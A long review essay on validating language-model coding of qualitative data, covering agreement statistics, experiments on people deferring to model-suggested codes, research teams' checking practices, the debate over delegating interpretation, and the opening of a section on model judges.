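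The thresholds are too strict for small samples. Camuffo and colleagues consider 30 to 50 texts enough for a yes-or-no code. If such a code applies to half of 30 texts, one changed decision moves kappa by about 0.07, enough to trigger an investigation. With 100 texts, it takes three changed decisions to trigger one.

Kappa can also stay stable when a model's coding changes substantially. Suppose human coders find mistrust in 40 of 200 texts. The old version of a model applies the code to too few texts, and the new version applies it to too many.

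| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly coded as mistrust | 30 | 40 |
| Missed | 10 | 0 |
| Wrongly coded as mistrust | 0 | 10 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of texts coded as mistrust | 15% | 25% |

Kappa changes by only 0.03, so the new version passes. But if the team used the old version for spring and the new one for autumn, it would report a rise of ten points that never happened. Comparing the two versions' codes text by text would reveal the problem, because all 20 texts that changed gained the code. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend comparing how often each label occurs, and for a study of trends this matters more than kappa.

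The same method can measure the effect of a revised codebook. In the example with the insurers, the team could take 200 of the spring interviews and code them under both definitions. If the old one gives 40 cases of mistrust and the new one gives the same 40 plus 12 more, the revision adds 6 points, with a standard error of

√[(0.06 − 0.06²) / 200] = 1.7 percentage points

That accounts for the whole apparent rise from 20% to 26%. The team could publish the adjusted figure, but if a model does the coding, they can usually afford to recode all the spring interviews. Human labels are more expensive to redo, but if they follow the old definition, people need to recode them too. Otherwise, the team will be scoring the model against outdated rules.

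If the codebook and the model have both changed, the team has to code the fixed sample with all four combinations of old and new codebook and model to separate their effects. It can only do this while the old model is still available, which is partly why Halterman and Keith used models that researchers can download and keep. With a hosted model, the team should run the comparison before the company withdraws it. The team also needs to record the codebook version, the coder or exact model, the prompt and the date for every code. Tai and Li's log of revisions adds the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the effect they expected, which makes it easier to notice when a revision has a different effect.

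A fixed sample of only old texts can miss changes that affect only new material. The people who coded the teachers' messages added a code for foreign-language teaching, and the messages they read came from a later period than those used to develop the original codebook. If few teachers had asked about foreign languages earlier, recoding old messages would have suggested that the new code made almost no difference. The team would also have to code some recent messages with the old codebook to see which codes those requests would have received.

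## Experiments on how people respond to codes suggested by a model

A person who reviews codes suggested by a model may approve some that they would not have chosen alone. Researchers can't detect this deference from the finished codes, because a code adopted from the model looks the same as one the reviewer would have assigned anyway. To measure it, they have to compare people who see suggestions with people who don't.

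### 410 annotators and three ways of showing suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran the largest such comparison on qualitative codes. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 410 paid online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccine decisions. The codebook had 20 codes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people coded each quote, and a code counted if at least three chose it.

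One group of annotators saw no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's codes in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and a fourth saw the codes as highlighted options in the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's codes the annotators also assigned.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
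| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimous agreement, which reached 38%. When Schroeder and colleagues used suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, the three-person majority assigned 65% of the suggested codes. They also repeated the text version with conversations from Boston and a different codebook, and annotators found the suggestions about as helpful as before.

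Annotators spent longer on a quote with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. In the New York experiments, annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did no worse on comprehension checks, so they were probably not just clicking through. But the checks used codes on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot, so they are weak evidence about deference on difficult quotes.

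The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to show. Without them, annotators found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, they found 19, which moved this motive from last to joint second among the three personal motives in the codebook. The published scores imply that GPT-4 suggested this code for about 18 quotes, about 15 of which were among the 19.

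Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's codes were the same in both tests, but its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average F1 likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

| Code | GPT-4's F1, unassisted labels | GPT-4's F1, assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
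| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mistrust or skepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The assisted annotators did not accept all of GPT-4's suggestions, and they continued to differ from it on unmet needs, for instance. But on several codes where GPT-4 and the unassisted annotators had agreed least, the assisted annotators ended up close to GPT-4. A team or developer that validates a model or builds test data with labels people produced by reviewing the model's output will therefore overstate the model's accuracy.

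### Why shared suggestions inflate agreement

Suppose half of a set of excerpts express mistrust of doctors. Two coders working separately are each right on 80% of the excerpts, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Now a model that is also right 80% of the time shows both coders the same suggestions. Its errors are unrelated to theirs. On each excerpt, each coder has a 75% chance of adopting the suggestion and otherwise decides alone. Both adopt it on 56.25% of excerpts, where they always agree. On the rest they agree 68% of the time, as before:

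0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.68 = 0.86

| | Coders working alone | Coders who see the same suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each coder | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two coders | 68% | 86% |
| Kappa between two coders | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Agreement between a coder and the model | 68% | 92% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three coders | 89.6% | 81.5% |

Kappa doubles although nobody codes any better. The last row shows a more serious problem. As with models that share errors, a majority vote removes few mistakes, because when the model is wrong, usually at least two of the three coders have adopted its error. Adding reviewers would make their agreement look better supported without removing the mistakes they all took from the model.

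A high kappa between assisted coders therefore shows that people who see the same suggestions tend to choose similar codes, which isn't evidence of reliability in the usual sense. To learn whether the codebook alone would lead them to the same codes, the team has to measure agreement before anyone sees the suggestions.

### Deference can correct mistakes

The New York experiment shows that suggestions changed people's codes, but not whether the codes got worse. An annotator may overlook a passing remark about a medical study, see the model's suggestion, reread the quote and rightly add the code. If that happened often, the assisted count of 19 quotes could be more accurate than the unassisted count of four. The unassisted annotators are a weak standard because their agreement in a pilot was only low to medium, depending on the code.

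Some details of the study suggest that annotators deferred to GPT-4 when it was wrong. In a screenshot of the form, a speaker praises a local organisation with activities for children and says, "You come, you get jobs". GPT-4 suggested the code for employers, but the codebook reserves that code for employers as a factor in health decisions, and the quote doesn't mention a health decision. GPT-4's F1 on that code rose from 0.50 to 0.91 when the reference came from assisted annotators, so they must have adopted most of its suggestions, including any others like this one.

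Other details suggest that annotators needed help. The published codebook's example for fear of the virus is a sentence about a church that helped to find childcare, which is also its example for civic organisations. If the annotators saw that example, they had good reason to be unsure what the code meant, and GPT-4's suggestions may have been a better guide than the codebook. F1 for fear of the virus rose from 0.44 to 0.89.

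To distinguish between the two explanations, an independent expert could judge the quotes that the assisted and unassisted groups coded differently, without knowing which group had chosen which codes, much as the expert did in Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages.

### Policy experts and German students

Online workers may defer to a model because they know little about the subject. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four policy experts who analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two experts received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and two worked without one. The experts with the list mostly merged or deleted its topics and rarely added their own. They settled on 12 topics, while the other two settled on 27. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and the experts had read different interviews, so the gap in length is weak evidence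 by itself.

All four experts discussed both lists and agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it came up in only a small part of the interviews. An expert who starts from the model's list and mainly edits it is unlikely to notice a topic like this.

In the second stage, each expert applied the 20 topics to one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and to another without them. Average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose for all four experts, but the size of the increase varied widely, from 0.60 to 0.62 for one and from 0.29 to 0.84 for another. Evidently experts can still defer to a model, but a sample of four is too small to estimate how common this is.

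Suggestions more than doubled the average speed of the three experts who were not interrupted, from 96 to 225 words a minute. Choi and colleagues link this to the experts' closer agreement with GPT-4, but the expert who sped up most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, was the one whose agreement with the model barely changed. Suggestions may save time simply because confirming a code on a long transcript is quicker than finding it. Differences between the interviews could also explain part of the change.

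An older experiment seems more reassuring. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students whether tweets supported, opposed, merely mentioned or were unrelated to government measures against the pandemic. Some students saw labels suggested by a small language model that the researchers had trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. Kappa was 0.48 among students without suggestions and 0.78 among those with this model's suggestions. On tweets with expert labels, accuracy was 71% without suggestions and 91% with them.

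Those accuracy figures can't show whether students resisted bad suggestions, because the model made hardly any. The test tweets came from the same 200 the researchers had used to build the model, and 97% of its suggestions on them were right. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, better than the group did.

The other tweets are a better test. Across the study, students accepted about 72% of suggestions, close to the model's 68% accuracy on tweets kept out of its training. They often rejected suggestions that were clearly wrong. For example, the model tended to label any mention of protective measures as a comment on government policy, including a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. Students changed 99 such labels from "comment" to "unrelated". They may have deferred more on subtler mistakes, but the study had no expert labels to check this.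 One group received suggestions that adapted to their answers, and Beck, Lee and colleagues removed a student from it who had accepted nearly everything at less than a second per tweet.

Some extra agreement is harmless. If two coders mark the same remark about mistrust but start the quotation at different sentences, nothing is lost when a model gives them common boundaries. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) separated agreement on boundaries from agreement on meaning. In their pilot, 18 people marked events in surveillance videos and labelled each one, including as normal or abnormal. With suggested segments, they worked 23% faster and more consistently, but the variety of labels they chose changed only slightly. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that people mainly used the suggestions as an editable guide to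 when events began and ended, though they don't rule out subtler effects on the labels. Researchers who test suggestions on interviews could also report agreement on quotation boundaries separately from agreement on codes.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Researchers can test whether people accept a model's errors by planting wrong suggestions in material with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The form presented each figure as the AI's answer, but the researchers had written the answers themselves, basing the errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

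| Planted error | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| Number that breaks a rule in the instructions | 31% |

Reviewers caught most errors they could find by comparing the figure with the table, but missed most that required them to apply a rule. Something similar may happen with codes. A reviewer can easily see that a quote doesn't mention doctors, but may not remember that the codebook excludes a belief common in the speaker's community. When GPT-4o coded the Apache Software Foundation's emails in Dunivin and colleagues' study, the errors in its two worst codes were mainly violations of written definitions, which would be the hardest kind for reviewers to catch.

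The 31% doesn't measure deference alone. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many people would have made the same mistake unaided. In one table, the suggested figure was correct for a technical reason, but only 21% of reviewers accepted it, even though deferring would have given them the right answer. This suggests that many didn't understand the rules.

A high rate of agreement with a model's errors can be a misleading measure of the model's influence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a model's wrong answers to factual questions 78.2% of the time and with its right answers 67.2% of the time. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so many participants may have found the wrong answer more plausible before they saw the model's.

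A week before the emissions study, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so making reviewers more sceptical might not have the same effect.

### Explanations, confidence and evidence

In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) found little sign that people judge a model's suggestions better when the model explains them. Twenty people wrote prompts asking GPT-4o to label the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, then inspected the results and revised their prompts at least four times. The participants then labelled 50 tweets themselves, and the researchers scored each person's prompts against their own labels. Accuracy improved for two of the eight people who saw GPT-4o's explanations and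 seven of the 12 who didn't.

This is weak evidence that explanations do harm. If they had no effect, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear about one time in six. The researchers also moved two people who had declined or turned off the explanations into the other group. The evidence is clearer that people who saw explanations gave more similar labels, with an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.25 among all participants. Participants labelled the tweets after a long session with GPT-4o's output, so even their own labels were not a fully independent standard.

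Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a stronger test in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with both an unassisted group and reference labels from careful human raters. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence score was low. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

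| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unassisted |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unassisted |
| Opposing arguments for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

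The quotations were the only version that helped raters when the assistant was right and did not harm them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters follow the assistant in both cases, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. The opposing arguments may have had no effect because they were twice as long as any other version, and many raters may have ignored them.

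The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. When Jain, Bridgers and colleagues later tested people from the same pool, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with confidence scores made raters significantly less accurate. Trained coders are probably more like these practised raters than like beginners, so an aid that helps new coders may stop helping as they gain experience.

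Practice may also explain part of the gain in the study's best result. Combined accuracy was 91.3% when the assistant decided the sentences on which it was confident and raters with quotations decided the rest. It was 89.3% when unassisted raters decided the rest, and the assistant alone scored 87.7%. But the raters with quotations could include people from the earlier rounds. Once the pool had more practice, combined accuracy with unassisted raters was 90.3%.

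For interview coding, the closest equivalent would be a model that points the coder to relevant passages and codebook rules without proposing a code. That seems worth testing, although the model could also mislead the coder by leaving out the passage that matters. Fact-checking also differs from coding because a quotation can settle whether a claim is true, while two people can read the same quotation and still disagree about whether it expresses mistrust.

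### Remedies for deference

Some measures would be easy to add to any coding project, but the experiments give little support for them.

| Measure | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the suggestions come from AI | Schroeder and colleagues | Annotators still assigned over 80% of them |
| Warn that the assistant can be wrong | Jain, Bridgers and colleagues | Raters still over-relied on verdicts shown with reasoning |
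| Pay a bonus to the most accurate 10% | Beck, Eckman and colleagues | No meaningful effect |
| Begin with three wrong suggestions | Beck, Eckman and colleagues | No meaningful effect on later decisions |
| Require the right answer with each rejection | Beck, Eckman and colleagues | Fewer rejections of both wrong and correct suggestions |

The warnings may have helped somewhat, but every assisted group received them, so the experiment could not measure their effect. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might work. The last measure matters for coding software, where accepting a suggestion often takes one click and rejecting it means searching a long codebook for an alternative. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' experiment, the extra work made people reject fewer suggestions. Accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct ones.

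Software could instead make acceptance take some effort, for example by asking for a written reason. A fair test of this needs good suggestions as well as bad ones, because a measure that makes people reject everything would also reduce deference. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on written justification, students decide whether to accept eight suggestions for improving their proposals, four sound and four flawed.

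The most direct remedy is to have people code the data before they see the model's suggestion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and others in which making people think before they took AI advice reduced over-reliance. But *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies found such measures made over-reliance worse. These findings concern decisions in general, and a direct comparison on qualitative codes would be more useful.

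The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement, but the study did not test what difference this made. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) first had two annotators check DeepSeek-V3's emotion labels on 40 Polish texts. The annotators agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers then went back to showing the labels.

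That result suggests the annotators deferred little to the model in this project, but two annotators and a few dozen texts are too few to establish this. The annotators had also reviewed the model's labels before labeling texts without them, so they may have learned how it tended to label. A better check would start with the blind round or randomize the order.

Having people code before they see the model's suggestions is useful even if they defer just as much afterwards, because it leaves a record of their own judgements. Suppose a coder codes 200 excerpts for mistrust, then sees the model's suggestions and changes 20 decisions. The team can calculate agreement from the original codes, then ask an expert to judge the 20 changes without knowing which version came first. If the expert prefers the new code in 16 cases, the suggestions mostly corrected oversights, but if the expert prefers the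 old code in 16, they mostly led the coder to abandon correct decisions. To limit the extra work, the team can do this for a random sample of the texts and show the coder suggestions from the start on the rest.

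## Reports from research teams that code with models

Most of the people in the deference experiments were online workers or students with no stake in the results. Researchers who code their own data know it better and have to defend what they publish, so they may check a model's work more carefully. Several teams have described how they checked a model's coding, but few also coded the same data without the model. Their accounts are therefore weaker evidence about deference than the experiments, though they show what checking involves in a real project.

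### Pew Research Center's trials

Every year Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, measures how governments and societies in 198 countries and territories restrict religion. Five trained coders spend about four months reading constitutions and reports from the US government, the United Nations and groups such as Human Rights Watch. For each country they answer more than 30 codebook questions, such as whether the government harassed religious groups that year. Two coders review each law, policy or event separately and then reconcile their answers.

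*Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Bestvater, 2026) describes two trials of whether commercial AI tools could speed up the search for relevant passages without making the data worse. Finding these passages is most of the work of coding the data.

| | NotebookLM (Google) | Nexis+ AI (LexisNexis) |
|---|---|---|
| When Pew tested it | December 2024 to February 2025 | July to August 2025 |
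| Task | Find and summarise relevant information in Pew's usual documents | Find and summarise news articles, with no list of sources |
| Earlier human coding used for comparison | 2021 | 2020 and 2022 |
| Coverage | Every question for five countries, some questions for eight more | Some questions for eight countries |

Pew's coders compared the summaries with the earlier human coding and verified every citation. They needed both checks because the two catch different errors. If the documents on one country describe eight attacks on churches and the tool lists five of them with accurate citations, only the comparison would reveal the three missing attacks. Only the citation check would show that the tool had answered a question correctly but cited a passage that doesn't support the answer.

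The comparison with human coders is fairer for NotebookLM, because it searched the same documents the coders had read. Nexis+ AI searched news articles, whereas Pew's coders had answered the 2022 questions from their standard sources alone. If Nexis+ AI reported an incident missing from the 2022 data, the coders may never have seen the article. The 2020 questions, on COVID-19 restrictions, are a fairer test of Nexis+ AI because the coders had also used news reports for those.

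Checking citations also limits how much time a tool can save. A team of five working for four months spends about two person-days on each country. The tool would save time only if the team could enter the questions, read the answers and verify the citations in less than that.

In both trials, people still decided how to code what the tools found. But a coder who reads only the retrieved material can't code an incident the tool left out, and a summary that answers a codebook question already suggests a code. Such a summary gives the coder more direction than the bare quotations that helped inexperienced fact-checkers in Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' experiment.

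A team at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, used NotebookLM on its own interviews. The tool summarised broad themes reasonably well, but it sometimes presented one person's comment as a theme or treated different words for the same feeling as separate patterns. A citation check would miss these errors because the quotation behind such a theme can be genuine. The team says it could spot them because it had conducted the interviews, read the transcripts closely and coded some of them by hand.

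### Reviewing every label

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) used a model to assign codes to 1,154 posts in which software developers discussed low-quality AI-generated content. One author wrote 40 initial codes after reading five of the 15 documents, and the team eventually settled on 15 codes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, then coded all the posts while another author reviewed its output at each step. The author who had written the initial codes then checked every label in four rounds and changed 234.

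That is far more checking than most teams do. The final dataset contains 1,603 code assignments, and the changes equal about 15% of that number. Whether 15% is a lot depends on how many codes were wrong. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 codes and a reviewer corrects 150. The team would report 150 changes whether 150 or 250 of the codes were wrong, but in the second case 100 errors would remain.

The reviewer had an advantage, having already read five of the 15 documents closely. If the reviewer changed a much higher share of labels in those five than in the other ten, that would suggest they deferred to the model when they had no earlier reading to rely on. Missing codes are also harder to notice than wrong ones. The final data has 176 posts with no code, and a reviewer going through a list of assigned labels has little reason to check those posts.

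*Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (Nyaaba, Min and colleagues, 2026) studied how three experienced researchers reviewed a model's codes. Each used a customised version of ChatGPT to analyse an interview transcript about teacher education in Ghana. All three modified, deleted and rejected codes, added their own and wrote comments, often because the model had taken a remark too literally or lost its emotional or institutional context. They most trusted codes that quoted the speaker, and found that the model's more abstract codes needed systematic revision.

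These are useful observations about what goes wrong, but they can't show that researchers resist a model's influence. The participants were told to revise the codes and then reflect on their revisions, and one research question was how they "change, refine, or reject" suggestions. Nobody analysed the same transcript without the tool, so the study can't measure deference.

### Reading some of the data first

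Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, designed a procedure to reduce this problem, citing Schroeder and colleagues' finding that suggestions influence reviewers. It works as follows:

1. Three models from different companies each read all the texts and propose codes with supporting quotations. Software confirms that every quotation appears in the data.
2. Another model merges the proposals into a draft codebook.
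3. Researchers code a random 10% of the texts (at least 50) without seeing any model output. Then they compare their codes with the draft, revise it and approve it.
4. The three models code all the texts, and a code counts if at least two of them assign it.
5. Researchers code a second random sample without seeing the models' decisions, and calculate agreement.

Choudhuri and colleagues tested this on 256 Stack Overflow discussions that another team had coded by hand in 2023. The discussions were about GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They ran a basic version and a fuller one, in which extra models criticised the output at each stage. Model calls cost about $14 per 100 discussions for the basic version and $34 for the fuller one.

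Two researchers coded 50 discussions blind and found no code that the models had missed. This is good evidence that the draft covered the common themes, but weaker evidence that it covered rare ones. A sample of 50 has an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of missing a theme that occurs in 5% of discussions, and a 61% chance of missing one that occurs in 1%. The two drafts also had 80 and 87 codes, so most ideas would have had some counterpart.

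Later checks of the coding gave different impressions. When two researchers read the models' reasons for the codes on a random tenth of the discussions, they found none that disagreed with the codebook. When they coded 50 discussions blind, their kappa with the models was 0.79 for the basic version and 0.85 for the fuller one. Those values are high, but people and models still made different choices on some codes. Accepting a defensible code is easier than arriving at it independently, and reading the reasons for assigned codes won't reveal the codes that the models missed.

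Agreement was lower with the team that had coded the discussions in 2023. Against that team's labels, the final coding had an F1 of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a single model that had built and applied its own codebook. On the researchers' own sample, F1 must have been at least 0.79, because kappa can't be higher than F1. Part of the gap comes from matching 72 codes to another team's categories. But the researchers had also learned the codebook by editing a draft that models wrote. When they coded the second sample, they couldn't see which codes the models had assigned, but they were using concepts that came largely from the models. The high agreement therefore shows that the researchers and models could apply the codebook in much the same way, but not that people starting from the texts would have chosen those concepts.

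### Disagreement as a way to improve the codebook

*Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026) suggests using models to make researchers think harder about their codes rather than to save them work. The notes describe a two-day workshop at Aarhus University in November 2026, where 17 participants used models to code "conversational repair" in talk between children, some of them autistic, and their caregivers. Repair is what speakers do when one of them hasn't heard or understood the other.

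Fusaroli argues that disagreements between a model and a human coder can reveal an unwritten rule, a gap in the codebook, or a case that can't be settled from the text. Suppose a child says "He took it" and the caregiver asks "Who?" The caregiver may not have understood, in which case this is repair, or may know the answer and be encouraging the child to say more. A codebook that defines repair as any request for clarification would include both. A model that follows the definition literally would code the exchange as repair, while an experienced coder who knows the family's habits might not.

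This resembles Tai and Li's audit of codebooks, but they want a codebook that produces better labels, whereas Fusaroli mainly wants to understand repair better and treats coding more text as secondary. In either case, researchers have to separate useful disagreements from ordinary mistakes, and there may be many mistakes in coding repair. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues found in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* that models agreed only weakly with human coders on repair in two collections of dialogue. The models had particular trouble recognising when a listener was signalling a problem. If this causes most of the disagreements, a team could spend days discussing them and learn little about its codebook.

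Fusaroli also objects to judging a model's coding by whether its kappa passes a threshold, and proposes accounting for the model's known errors in the statistical analysis. The corrections that use a random sample of human codes are one way to do that.

### Classifying private conversations

AI companies code too much text to run most of these checks. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere used language models to classify a large sample of users' messages, for instance by topic and by whether they concerned work. To protect users' privacy, no person read the messages, so the researchers compared the models' labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

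Such a test shows whether the model can apply the categories to chatbot conversations in general, but not how often it is wrong on the company's own data. People who agreed to publish their conversations may write about different topics, or in a different style, from other users. The statistical corrections don't solve this, since they require people to code a random sample of the same collection.

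The human labels may not be a reliable standard, since trained coders in Liu and colleagues' study often disagreed about the educators' messages. Those coders used 72 codes, so a company that asks only whether a message concerns work should get more consistent answers. A company could check its own data without breaking its privacy rules if some users agreed to let people read and code their conversations, although those users might also be unusual.

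### The dispute over delegating interpretation

Some qualitative researchers would object to a model coder even if it passed every check. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, a widely used method. Nyaaba and colleagues summarise it as one in which researchers actively construct codes and themes rather than discovering them in the data. In a 2025 open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, which more than 400 researchers signed, Braun, Clarke and their co-authors argue that a model predicts text statistically and can't make meaning. They also argue that people should do this kind of research, and that the technology harms the environment and exploits workers, especially in poorer countries.

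Better agreement statistics would not answer any of these objections. If the aim is to learn what a particular researcher, with a particular history, comes to understand by reading the interviews, a model that reproduces the codes does not provide that understanding.

Researchers at the other extreme regard coding as measurement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) study the coding of messages that participants send one another during economic experiments. They consider this coding, which research assistants usually do, slow and costly work that a model can take over if it is reliable enough. They propose a standard for judging that reliability and test it on data from three published articles.

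Halterman and Keith describe a "positivist assumption" that supports this view, namely that every coding error comes from either an incomplete definition or a mistake in applying a complete one. On this assumption, Marcus's remark has a correct code once the team has finished its codebook, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a model finds it. Braun and Clarke would deny that any codebook could settle what the remark means.

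Many teams take a middle position, letting models do some of the coding while people stay responsible for interpreting it. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that AI tools help sort open-ended survey answers into categories, while researchers design the analysis and interpret the results. Pew promises that a report's methodology section will describe any meaningful use of AI. Choudhuri and colleagues say that researchers keep every interpretive decision. They offer their procedure to teams that already use AI, without claiming that everyone should use AI.

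Under this compromise, it is difficult to decide where interpretation begins. In Choudhuri and colleagues' procedure, the models look for both what people say and the assumptions behind their answers, and they choose which quotations to use as evidence. Most qualitative researchers would call that interpretation. The team can overrule all of it, but they have read only part of the data without the models' help. The problem is more acute with Nyaaba and colleagues' tool because they based it partly on Braun and Clarke's method, for which the open letter rejects generative AI.

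The objection about meaning is strong when a study is meant to offer a researcher's own interpretation, but much weaker when it reports a percentage. A health service that wants to know how many patients mistrust doctors needs a clear definition of mistrust and an estimate of the labeling errors, and a model could label the data well without understanding mistrust. The ethical objections apply equally to both kinds of study.

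Nesta's team and Choudhuri and colleagues both believe that people who have read the data themselves are better at catching a model's errors, and this part of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could assign some analysts to read all the interviews and others to read only a model's summary, then give both groups a draft analysis with planted mistakes. If the analysts who read the interviews caught many more of the mistakes, even teams that treat coding as measurement would have a reason to keep reading the data themselves.

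### Why researchers report overruling models

Researchers describe changing and rejecting a model's codes, while the crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment adopted most of them. Some of this contrast comes from what each report counts. Baltes and colleagues report 234 changes, which implies that roughly 85% of the labels stayed as they were, close to the share of GPT-4's codes that majorities of the crowd workers assigned. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one describes a single reviewer and the other a vote among five people, but they don't suggest that the researcher overruled the model much more often than the crowd workers did.

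The reviewer in Baltes and colleagues' study may have kept most of Claude's labels because they were right or because they were already there. The researchers can't tell which, because they had no comparison group like the one in the experiment.

Researchers are also more likely to report overruling a model than accepting its codes. They can explain in a memo why they deleted a code, but when they read a plausible one and move on, they have nothing to record and may not remember it later. The five actions in Nyaaba and colleagues' study are all interventions, so a list of them would look much the same whether the participants accepted 30% or 90% of the model's codes.

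Selective reporting probably widens the gap. Researchers decide which projects to write up, and journals expect them to show that people stayed in control. A team whose reviewer approved nearly everything has little reason to describe the review in detail, and a team that gave up on a model may never publish. Teams that document their checks are therefore likely to be among the more careful ones.

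Some of the difference may still be real. These researchers wrote or approved the codebooks they used, and some had read much of the data, whereas crowd workers had seen neither before. But expertise alone doesn't prevent deference, since the policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study also moved towards GPT-4's codes when they could see them. Choudhuri and colleagues come closest to separating careful review from deference, because they coded one sample blind and reviewed the models' reasons on another. Doing both on the same texts would have been a better test.

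## Tests of language models as judges of other models' answers

AI developers, like researchers who code interviews, have large amounts of text to label. To find out whether a new chatbot is better than the old one, someone has to read thousands of answers and decide which are good. Many developers now give this work to a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. The judge's prompt usually contains a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer, which serves the same purpose as a codebook in qualitative coding.

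### How a judge works

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three ways to set up a judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example out of 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a solution to compare the answer with.

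Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One chatbot replies "Canberra", and another writes three well-organised paragraphs about Sydney. If the rubric lists accuracy, detail and clarity without ranking them, a judge could follow it and still prefer the second answer.

A wrong answer can also mislead a model that is able to solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to three when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and the grading prompt included its solution as a reference.

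Rubrics can be as vague as codebooks. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, cite a scale for short stories whose top score means "highly complex and elaborate throughout". They had a model rate texts several times and write out its reasoning, and kept the reasoning only when the rating matched a person's. A second model used the kept reasoning to write a more detailed rubric, which raised models' agreement with people and with each other. The reasoning may not match the people's own, since a model can reach the same score for different reasons.

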